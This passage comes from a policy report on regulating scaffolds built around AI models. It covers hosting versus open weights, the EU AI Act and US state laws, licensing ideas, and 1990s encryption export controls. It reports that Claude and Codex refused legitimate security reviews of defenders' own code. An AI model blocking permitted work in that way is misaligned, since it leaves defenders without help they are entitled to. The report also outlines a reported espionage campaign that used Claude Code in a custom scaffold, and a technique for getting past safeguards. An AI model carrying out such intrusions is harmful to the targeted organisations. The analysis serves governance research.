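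The table compares a hosted model with open weights, which a customer can run on rented cloud chips or private machines.

| | Hosted by the developer | Open weights, rented chips | Open weights, private machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, outputs and tool requests | host has them | cloud company usually can't read them | only the user has them |
| Amount of use | tokens | chips and running time | only the user knows |
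| Identity | account, sometimes ID | account | no account |
| Scaffold's code and purpose | mostly hidden | mostly hidden | hidden |
| Ending access | host closes the account | user can move the weights elsewhere | nobody can |

A host can also respond to scaffolds that appear after release. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new ways to increase a model's dangerous abilities, and then retest the model. If a published scaffold makes a hosted model dangerous, the host can add a filter or withdraw the model. A developer that has released the weights can warn people, but it can't change the copies they already have.

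### An espionage campaign built around Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected someone using Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

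The group had built its own scaffold around Claude Code. The scaffold tracked each attack's progress, controlled when it moved to the next phase and combined results from many sessions. It gave smaller jobs, such as scanning a network, to separate copies of Claude. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs, and the group's development work went mainly into connecting them. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

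Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which no person could keep up by hand. The accounts also sent Claude far more data than it wrote back, which suggested that it was sorting through stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader. Detecting either sign requires comparing many requests.

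During its ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and began prototyping systems that would give earlier warning. The company does not say when the campaign began, so we don't know how long the attackers worked before anyone noticed. There was also evidence that they had handed other teams continuing access to victims' networks, which banning Claude accounts would not end.

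The bans also left the group's scaffold intact, because it ran on machines that Anthropic didn't control. The group could probably have connected it to another model, as Provos did with his flaw-finding scaffold.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but it could directly see only the group's use of Claude, not the hours people spent building the scaffold or working with other tools. Anthropic didn't compare the scaffold with plain Claude Code, so the case doesn't show how much capability the scaffold added. Claude also made mistakes that people had to catch, such as reporting stolen passwords that didn't work.

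Still, the group used a commercially available model in a custom scaffold to break into real organisations, and the model's maker could interrupt them because it hosted the model. If they had run open weights on their own machines, the maker would have had no accounts to ban, and detection would have depended mostly on the victims.

### Access tiers as a licence

A host can also decide in advance who may use which abilities. In early June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledged that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of hacking ability like Mythos's. Making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a public model that handled this by blocking much security work, including harmless work.

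The current versions are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Fable's classifiers block high-risk requests such as penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) and writing exploits, along with most biology research. An older, less capable Claude model answers these requests instead.

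This arrangement complicates a red line based on what a model can do. The two products have the same underlying abilities but differ in the software on Anthropic's servers and in which customers Anthropic admits, so a regulator would have to judge the whole service.

Customers who need fewer restrictions for security work can apply for one of three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

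| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | organisations and individuals | none by default | two days |
| Red Team Access | authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | organisations | 75 | two weeks |
| Specialized Access | authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | organisations | 25 | none |

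Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details. For Red Team Access, they must also attest that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use, and they must provide evidence of real security work. A small testing firm, for example, needs at least two testers with recognised certificates and a recent report or client reference. The US government helps review applications for the highest tier. Forbidden uses at every tier include extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data.

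The programme works much like a licence. Anthropic checks the applicant, limits the permitted activities, normally keeps records of use and can withdraw access. But Anthropic is a private company that sets the terms and enforces them at its sole discretion. An applicant it turns down can apply again after seven days. The terms don't bind other developers, so a customer who loses access can try a competitor.

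The licence for work inside an organisation covers people and purposes. Applicants describe what their team does and how it will use Claude. The listed requirements don't include their scaffold's code, so an approved team can rewrite its control loop without applying again.

The rules are stricter for anyone selling the result. Sellers need separate approval for each service or product and have to explain how it works and what customers receive. Anthropic accepts applications for services whose staff review the results before customers see them, and for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. This comes close to licensing a scaffold, and it is feasible because the host controls the model and the product has an identifiable seller. Neither condition holds when five programmers run DeepSeek-R1 for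 themselves.

A host can also supply the scaffold itself. According to Pogorelec, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme if they do so through Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner. They can have their code searched for flaws without getting general access to the model's hacking ability.

### Blocking the defenders

Many security workers consider the safeguards clumsy. Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, collected complaints in the week of Fable 5's release. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, said the model refused even to read a security-related blog post. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, found that just asking for secure code could trigger the switch to a weaker model.

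*Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, 2026) is an engineer's account of asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He could have applied for verification, but objected to waiting several days, handing over his ID and giving up any exemption from data retention. He points out that criminals don't apply for approval and can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

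Andrew Ng, the co-founder of Coursera, describes a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. His team asked Claude Code with Fable 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of OpenWorker, its open-source agent. Neither would complete the review, though Codex listed possible lines of attack before refusing to go further. The team then completed it by running two open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, in OpenWorker itself. Ng adds that Hugging Face had also turned to GLM 5.2 when closed models failed to help it respond to an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI.

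We can't tell from these accounts how often the safeguards block legitimate work, since people rarely write about requests that went through. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic concedes that its general models "block most cyber work" and says it is trying to reduce false positives. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and the company considers the safeguards equally robust. The drop in blocks isn't enough by itself to establish that robustness, because blocks would also fall if more harmful requests got through.

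A far blunter restriction followed the release of Fable 5, which was suddenly shut down in June under US limits (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*). *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 security experts asked the government to reverse the decision, arguing that it took a tool away from defenders while GLM-5.2 filled the gap. Fable 5 was back by 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a technique for getting past the safeguards had prompted the controls, and that a new classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases.

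Hosting the model let Anthropic withdraw it, change its safeguards and restore it within a few weeks, and the change applied to every user. But the withdrawal also cut off defenders, while anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 could keep using it.

### Customer checks and monitoring

The espionage campaign involved many sessions, so a host that examined each request separately and then deleted it could have missed the pattern. For this reason Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for at least 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule applies wherever customers use these models, including on other companies' clouds.

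Many customers found this hard to accept, especially in regulated industries. A law firm may hold privileged documents, and a drug company may hold confidential safety reports. A company that starts storing data with a new firm may have to notify all its customers and change their contracts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposes, as a compromise, that the records stay in cloud storage the customer controls. Automated systems search them for signs of misuse and send any alerts to the customer's own staff. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

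The compromise works well for a bank whose login details have been stolen, because the bank wants to be alerted. It offers less protection if the customer is the attacker, because the alert then goes to the attacker. Anthropic's real-time classifiers would still apply, but they evaluate requests as they arrive and can miss a pattern that takes weeks to develop.

None of this covers people who run open weights on rented chips. Goemans and colleagues consider three ways cloud companies could watch for misuse.

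Know-your-customer rules would require cloud companies to check who their customers are, much as banks do. Critics say these rules conflict with other laws, including privacy law. An identity check also doesn't reveal what a customer is running.

Cloud companies could instead monitor content. If the company runs the model for its customers, software could scan a targeted part of the traffic and keep logs only when it finds a strong sign of a particular misuse, such as work on a pathogen. If customers run their own models on rented hardware, the company would need better confidential computing, which uses protected areas of a chip to keep data secret during processing. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the required scale would be legal or commercially viable even then.

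The least intrusive method is to look only for unusual amounts or patterns of computation. It might catch a long automated search for software flaws. But if ordinary businesses also run agents for days, such a search may not stand out.

Combining these signals would work better than using any one of them. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, and 100 of them are planning attacks. A content scanner flags 90 of the attackers and 1% of the other customers, which is about 10,000 false alarms. Suppose also that 80% of the flagged attackers show a spike in computation, but only 2% of the other flagged customers do. If the company investigates only flagged customers with a spike, it will investigate 72 attackers and about 200 innocent customers. More than a quarter of those investigated would be attackers, compared with fewer than one in a hundred using the scanner alone.

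The calculation assumes that the two signals are independent among innocent customers. In practice, a security company might set off both every week, so the cloud company would also need to know which customers do legitimate security work. Rival cloud companies would have to cooperate too, or an attacker could split the work among them.

### After the weights are released

Before releasing weights, a developer can test the model, choose what to leave out of its training data and train it to refuse harmful requests. After release, each user decides which safeguards to keep. The classifiers that distinguish Fable from Mythos run on Anthropic's servers, but someone who downloads a model doesn't have to run anything similar. Trained refusals come with the weights, but people have already made versions of open-weight models that no longer refuse.

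When a model runs on private machines, no host can keep records or close accounts. A government can still limit who owns large clusters, prosecute people who commit crimes and make targets harder to attack. Goemans and colleagues give the example of the US government's AI Action Plan, which requires federally funded researchers to order synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers with robust screening. Such checks work regardless of which model or scaffold someone used, but only for dangers that involve something a supplier can refuse to sell.

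The value of hosting also depends on how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. The hacking results suggest a gap of about four months for attacks on browser engines and a larger one for finding flaws in heavily examined code. A few months gives defenders time to repair software but is very short compared with the decades the draft treaty might have to last.

A ban on large training runs could make the gap between hosted models and released weights last longer, which would make hosting more useful to a regulator than it is now. But people could still improve the scaffolds around the weights they already had, use more computation on each task, or train those models a little on the outputs of hosted ones. Hosts would see only part of the last of these and none of the others.

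Ng argues that releasing weights makes software safer. Attackers now have agents that find flaws quickly, so defenders need models that won't refuse to help them. Open weights also let a hospital or law firm keep its data on its own machines, and no company or government can switch the model off during an emergency. He also wants open scaffolds, so that users don't depend on one company's product.

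The argument for releasing weights is persuasive when attackers can already get the same abilities from another open-weight model, since withholding one more mainly inconveniences defenders. It is weaker when a model is the first to have a dangerous ability. Its developer could offer defenders hosted access while they repair the most important flaws, then publish the weights some months later. If the developer publishes immediately, attackers get the same ability before the repairs are done, and the weights can't be taken back.

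## How AI laws and proposals treat software built around a model

Anthropic's verification programme resembles a licence, but a private company wrote its terms. Legislatures have also written rules for AI, and most of the duties concerning dangerous capabilities fall on whoever trained the model.

Suppose the five programmers who built a scaffold around DeepSeek-R1 form a company and sell the finished agent to businesses in Paris and San Francisco. They have not trained anything, but the agent finds and exploits software flaws far better than the same model does in an ordinary scaffold.

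### Models and systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates systems and models separately, systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The company's agent, with its tools, memory and control loop, is a system, and DeepSeek-R1 is a model inside it.

The rules for models rely heavily on training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. They aren't binding on companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider has to document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, with some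 exemptions for open-source models.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission advises providers who do so to describe the model's expected tool use. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII include the tools a model has access to, so a scaffold could help bring a model under these rules.

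Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. If the Commission designated it anyway, the new duties would fall on DeepSeek, and the five programmers would remain the provider of a system.

Under the EU AI Act, a system provider's duties depend mainly on what the system is for. High-risk uses include recruitment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed the rules for these uses to December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). In draft guidance from May 2026, the European Commission proposed treating a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses.

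The company could therefore face heavy duties for a mediocre office assistant that it advertises for every purpose, including recruitment. It could probably avoid those duties for the much more dangerous hacking agent by limiting it to software testing and ruling out the listed uses, because the test doesn't depend on how much ability the scaffold adds.

The company does have one new duty specific to agents. Since August 2026, providers of systems that interact with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. Mayer Brown notes that under the Commission's final guidelines, an agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting.

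The company could become the provider of a model it didn't train in one case. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, whoever builds it into a system and sells that system in the EU counts as the model's provider. This rule prevents a model from entering the market with nobody responsible for it, and it applies whether the software around the model is a sophisticated scaffold or a plain chat window.

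### One third of the original compute

The Commission also says that someone who changes another company's model generally takes over a provider's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". A broad reading could include adding a scaffold, though a lawyer would object that a scaffold doesn't change the model itself.

The Commission then gives a more practical test, which is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. A scaffold uses no training compute, so the company stays outside the rule however capable its agent is.

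A third of DeepSeek-R1's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the draft treaty would let anyone use to train a new model. The round of distillation estimated earlier in this report, at 6 × 10^20 FLOP, would have to be more than 2,000 times larger to reach that threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking and says it may change its approach.

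The EU's count is stricter than the draft treaty's in other respects. When deciding whether a model passes 10^25 FLOP, a provider must include the computation used to generate private training data, even data it throws away. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. Any further training by the original provider is also added to the same model's total.

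That closes two of the gaps in the treaty but makes little difference to the result. In the earlier example, one round of generating attempts and training on the successes took 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP. DeepSeek could repeat it about 2,300 times before R1 reached 10^25. When a small model is distilled from a frontier model's outputs, the count also leaves out the compute that trained the frontier model.

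It is less clear whether computation spent on the scaffold itself counts. The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the Act refers to methods intended to enhance a model before deployment. A strict official might therefore count a developer's automated search for a better scaffold before release. A customer's search after release would fall outside the Act's wording.

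The compute threshold may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) reported, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, that the Commission had made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year. The Commission had postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, where a rule about tools and scaffolds would fit more naturally.

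### Testing a model with other people's scaffolds

The EU deals with scaffolds most directly in the rules for testing models. Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) covers models, not systems, but providers who sign it agree that their risk assessments should consider, as far as they can foresee, the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs.

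The Code sets two minimum standards for tests. Signatories must elicit at least as much capability from the model as the relevant kind of attacker could. They must also test the model the way people are expected to use it, including with equivalent scaffolds and tools. To judge expected use, they consider the integrations they plan themselves and those they know customers use with similar models.

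If the five programmers had built their agent on a signatory's model, and the signatory knew about the agent, the signatory would have to test the model with an equivalent scaffold. If the scaffold were private, the signatory could only guess at its design. An automated search such as Meta-Harness, which tried about 60 scaffolds in a few hours, could improve the guess. The code drafted by Samwald and colleagues requires state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities, so signatories may eventually have to run such searches on dangerous tasks.

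The duty continues after release. Signatories monitor how people use the model, and the Code suggests they watch software repositories, public forums and social media. They must update their risk report if they have good reason to think the case for releasing the model no longer holds. The Code's examples include access to additional tools, more computation at inference, and a material change in how other software uses the model. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

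This is a sensible way to deal with public scaffolds, particularly for hosted models. It also gives model developers a reason to learn what their largest customers are building. It is harder for outsiders to judge how well developers test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight AI companies disclose with the Code's standard. Companies disclosed, among other things, flexible token limits in hacking tests and results over five attempts in tests related to weapons. Five attempts would be weak evidence of what an operator with a thousand copies could do.

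The Code also applies to very few companies. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the safety chapter said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They doubted that the 10^25 threshold would keep identifying the right ones. The Commission gained the power to fine model providers in August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal requests on 24 August. This part of the Act does not cover companies that only build systems around those providers' models.

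### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has a higher threshold. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Even if a court treated a scaffold as a modification, the computation used to build it would be far too small to affect whether a model meets the threshold.

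The definition of a frontier developer is narrower still. It covers someone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it. The law therefore seems not to cover a company that adds a little training to somebody else's frontier model, and it certainly doesn't cover the five programmers. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

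The law deals with scaffolds in one place, its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". A model that writes an exploit clearly contributes, so its developer can't ignore the risk just because another company's scaffold was involved. The developer must assess the risk and report a serious incident, while the company that built the scaffold may report an incident as a member of the public but doesn't have to.

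Legislators expected to revisit these limits, and wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risks and need more legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour keeping a compute threshold, because compute meets all of them well and a scaffold's effect on capability meets them badly.

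New York's RAISE Act began with a similar definition. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from these if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* points out that the New York bill had a narrower standard of liability, under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

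The distillation clause follows capability from one model to another, which the EU's count does not do. But the people who drafted the treaty estimate that a 10^24 FLOP run costs about a million dollars. At that rate, $5 million would pay for thousands of rounds like the one in the earlier example. In any case, the clause does not cover a company that trains no models.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Those standards could require the six companies to review their own scaffolds, but they wouldn't bind the five programmers, who haven't signed anything.

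### Rules for systems, companies and agents

Goemans and colleagues want to keep rules for models and add others. The table lists their main proposals alongside a scoring system that Watson proposes in *Beyond Compute* (2025). That system would count many things besides training compute.

| Approach | Trigger | Who has the duty | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better testing standards | development or release of a powerful model | model developer | nobody can foresee every scaffold |
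| Monitoring after release | a new way to raise the model's abilities | model developer | private scaffolds stay hidden, and nobody can recall weights |
| System rules | a system far more capable than its base model | system provider | regulators have to find these few among many providers |
| Company rules | an organisation's size, spending or activities | the organisation | small firms and open-weight users escape |
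| Agent rules | letting agents act or interact without supervision | agent's supplier or operator | private operators can ignore them |
| Weighted score | a total across 13 factors | lawmakers would have to choose | one dangerous skill barely changes the total |

Goemans and colleagues think developers should test what an actor with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than look for the most it could ever do. A tester might assume a team of three with $10,000 and a month. This makes the testing finite, but the results go out of date. If inference costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the same $10,000 will buy far more attempts a year later.

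Rules for systems would affect the five programmers most directly. Goemans and colleagues suggest that providers of unusually capable systems, particularly in coding, hacking and AI research, should run safety tests and add safeguards, much as model developers do. Most products built on AI models would be exempt because they add little to what the model can already do. Existing laws on product liability and data protection give system providers some responsibility, though usually after something has gone wrong.

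Company rules concern how an organisation makes decisions. Goemans and colleagues take the idea partly from *Entity-based regulation in frontier AI governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, which proposes regulating large AI developers as organisations instead of model by model. A company's spending on AI research would be a suitable trigger for the rules. A company they covered might need a safety committee, protected channels for staff to report concerns, and an internal review before it releases a powerful new scaffold. A strict version would require the company to register or get authorisation.

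This works well for large developers. A company such as OpenAI can improve a model, its scaffold and its inference budget in the same month, and one set of internal controls can cover all three. An inspector doesn't have to decide which of them caused the gain. But the five programmers would fall below any spending threshold that singles out frontier developers, and lowering the threshold to include them would bring in thousands of ordinary software firms. Goemans and colleagues also worry that authorisation would protect established companies from competition, and that internal controls could become mere paperwork.

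Agent rules are based on what people allow an agent to do. A bank might let an agent read accounts but not move money, or require it to identify itself to other agents. The EU's new disclosure rule is a small step in this direction. Such rules would apply to the programmers' agent regardless of how it gained its abilities. They would help when a legitimate customer used it carelessly, but an attacker who controlled the software could remove the limits.

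Watson's proposal would replace the compute threshold with a score. Officials rate a system from 0 to 10 on each factor, multiply each rating by its weight and add up the results:

score = Σ (rating × weight).

Training compute has a weight of 7%, while the factor for scaffolding and tool use has a weight of only 4%. A scaffold would also affect other factors, such as autonomy (11%), emergent capabilities (11%) and inference compute (9%). Suppose the company's work raises scaffolding from 2 to 9, autonomy from 2 to 8, emergent capabilities from 4 to 7 and inference compute from 3 to 8. The total score then rises by about 1.7 points out of 10 (0.28 + 0.66 + 0.33 + 0.45).

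The score would at least reflect the change, which none of the compute thresholds would. But an average is a poor way to enforce a red line, because a system that could reliably attack power grids and do nothing else might score lower than a versatile, harmless assistant. Watson also lists the weights without deriving them, and some factors could move the score the wrong way. Value alignment, for example, counts for 8%, so a better-behaved system would score higher unless officials reversed that scale.

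### Is the base model the real constraint?

All these proposals assume that scaffolds matter enough to justify new rules. Critics could reply that the base model determines what any scaffold can achieve, so regulators should focus on the few companies that train the best models.

The hacking results partly support them. Scaffolds did little to reduce Mythos's lead in writing browser exploits, but a newly trained model nearly closed the gap. For exploits of this difficulty, controlling the best models looks far more useful than licensing scaffolds.

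The argument is weaker for finding software flaws, because older open-weight models in good scaffolds have found serious ones in heavily examined code. It also depends on the best models staying under their developers' control. Once developers release the weights of a model capable of a dangerous task, rules for developers can do little about that model, and differences in what users can do with it come largely from their scaffolds and computing budgets.

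Goemans and colleagues also consider the objection that these new rules are premature, since regulators have limited staff and spreading them across models, systems, companies, agents and clouds could produce an inefficient patchwork. They accept that some of the ideas may prove unworkable, but think it would be worse to start designing them after the rules for models had failed. That is a good reason to develop the tests now, but not yet to require a licence.

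### A licence for significant uplift

Such a licence would have to define what Goemans and colleagues call "significant uplift", the extra capability that a system adds to its model. Defining it as a large improvement over the base model would work badly, because the danger depends on which capability improves. In the office experiments, a scaffold raised Gemma 4 26B from 5% to 99% at spotting anomalies in sensor data, which is harmless. A much smaller improvement in writing browser exploits could matter a great deal.

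A better definition would name the dangerous task, the result and the computing budget. For example:

*A company needs a licence to supply an AI system that completes at least 20% of an official set of exploit-writing tasks, using up to 50 million tokens per task, if the same model completes less than 10% of them in the regulator's reference scaffold.*

The 20% condition is the red line, and the 10% condition determines who is responsible. If the model did nearly as well in an ordinary scaffold, the duty should fall on the model's developer. The regulator would have to publish the reference scaffold and keep it fixed for some time. Otherwise, the measured uplift would shrink as public scaffolds improved, even though the system stayed just as dangerous.

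So the rule can be drafted, and running the tests needn't be expensive. Telling a 10% success rate from a 20% one takes roughly 200 tasks for each scaffold, by the usual statistical standards. AISI's long hacking runs cost about $10 each on average, so testing two scaffolds would cost around $4,000. Building 200 realistic tasks and keeping them secret would cost much more, and ExploitBench has only 41 tasks.

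Deciding who would do the measuring is harder. The model's developer doesn't have the scaffold. The company has it, but also has a reason to test its system badly. Giving every applicant a set of realistic attack tasks would also spread the material the regulator wants to contain. That leaves government testers or approved auditors, who would need access to the working system.

The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. If one person could do each evaluation in that time, the unit could complete about 400 a year. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider, so at one evaluation per risk, the unit could fully test about 100 systems a year. That is plenty for 15 model developers,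 but it would be far too few if the rules covered every company selling a capable agent, especially since the staff have other work.

A company may also edit its scaffold's control loop several times a week, and any edit might push the system over the threshold. The regulator could require a new test only for major changes, or approve a range of changes in advance, as medical device regulators do for some AI products. Either way, it would have to rely on the company to recognise which edits need a new test.

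Most early applicants would probably be security firms such as AISLE and XBOW, since they openly sell systems that find flaws. A licence could be useful because it would make these firms check their customers. It would do less against a criminal group that never sells its scaffold. The law could also cover private use, but inspectors would have the same difficulty finding the scaffold as under the draft treaty.

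Lawmakers would also have to decide whether publishing a scaffold's source code counts as supplying a system. If it doesn't, the five programmers could avoid the licence by putting their code on GitHub and letting customers download DeepSeek-R1 themselves. If it does, the government would require a licence to publish source code, as the United States did with encryption software in the 1990s.

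## Export controls on encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with a secret key can read it. For most of the 1990s, Americans needed a government licence to sell strong encryption abroad or post its source code on the internet. The government wanted to keep reading the messages of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers, but businesses needed the same software to protect credit card numbers and trade secrets. A licence requirement for scaffolds would face similar difficulties, because scaffolds are also easy to copy and mostly have ordinary uses. Scher and colleagues cite the encryption rules as a precedent for the research restrictions in their draft treaty.

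### A munition measured in bits

Until the end of 1996, encryption software was on the United States Munitions List, along with tanks, body armour and radar. The entry covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", as quoted in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1996).

That would have covered many ordinary products, so the government gradually made exceptions, which the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes. Software for banking transactions, for example, could use encryption of any strength. From 1992, mass-market software could move to the Commerce Department's less strict list if its keys were 40 bits or shorter.

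Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine called Deep Crack for less than $250,000. It could break only the widely used 56-bit DES encryption method, and it tried about 90 billion keys a second. For each key length, the table shows how long a machine of that speed would need to try every key, and when the government allowed exports of mass-market software using keys of that length.

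| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Exports allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds | from 1992 |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9 days | by 1999 |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6.5 years | from January 2000 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^20 years | from January 2000 |

Key length appeals to regulators for some of the same reasons as training compute. It's a single number that the developer knows in advance and officials can check. The State Department checked it with a "vector test", in which it sent the company test data and a random key, the company encrypted the data with its product, and officials compared the result with the correct answer. No comparable test exists for scaffolds, because there is no correct output that a permitted scaffold should produce.

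A company could have exceeded the limit by encrypting the same data twice, with a different 40-bit key each time. Trying every pair of keys would then take up to 2^80 attempts, although a cleverer attack using a very large memory would need far fewer. The rules allowed a product to contain both permitted encryption methods, RC2 and RC4, only if no data went through both. In effect, this stopped companies from combining permitted components into something stronger than the limit. A scaffold can create a similar combination by calling a permitted model many times.

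The rules also required that neither the user nor any other program be able to change the encryption or the key length, so the government usually relaxed controls only on object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which is hard to modify. The source code stayed on the munitions list. Even so, a free program called Fortify later modified the export version of Netscape's web browser to use 128-bit keys.

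In 1995 Damien Doligez, a computer scientist in France, needed eight days and about 120 workstations to break a message encrypted by Netscape's export version. Three years later, a machine built for that encryption method and as fast as Deep Crack could have done it in seconds. As computing got cheaper, the 40-bit limit left exported products less secure every year, and software companies pressed harder for a change. A fixed limit on training compute has the opposite effect, because progress in algorithms makes the permitted models more capable, so the pressure for change comes from people worried about safety.

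### Keys for the government

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called key escrow, under which people could use strong encryption if the government could get the keys. The Clipper chip, designed for telephones, used 80-bit keys. Each chip also had its own key, which the government split between two agencies. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls.

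The Clipper chip sent identifying data with each call so that investigators could decrypt the call, and it protected this data with a 16-bit checksum. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that a user could forge the data by trying random values until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would still go through, but investigators couldn't decrypt it. Few people bought Clipper phones.

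The idea that officials should be able to recover encryption keys remained in the software export rules for several years. In late 1996 the administration offered companies temporary permission to export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for officials to recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (Hecker, 2000) describes another exception, for products that would not encrypt anything until officials could recover the key without the user's knowledge.

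Hosted AI models involve a similar bargain, since customers get a strong ability if they let the host monitor its use. But a host can enforce the bargain much more easily than the government could with Clipper, because customers can't tamper with the model.

### PGP and the printed page

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in 1991. Other people posted it on the internet, and it soon reached users abroad. The US government investigated him for about three years for possibly exporting a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges, so no court decided whether posting a program online counted as exporting it. Later that year, new rules defined export to include posting encryption software on any site that foreigners could reach, unless the poster took precautions to keep them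 out.

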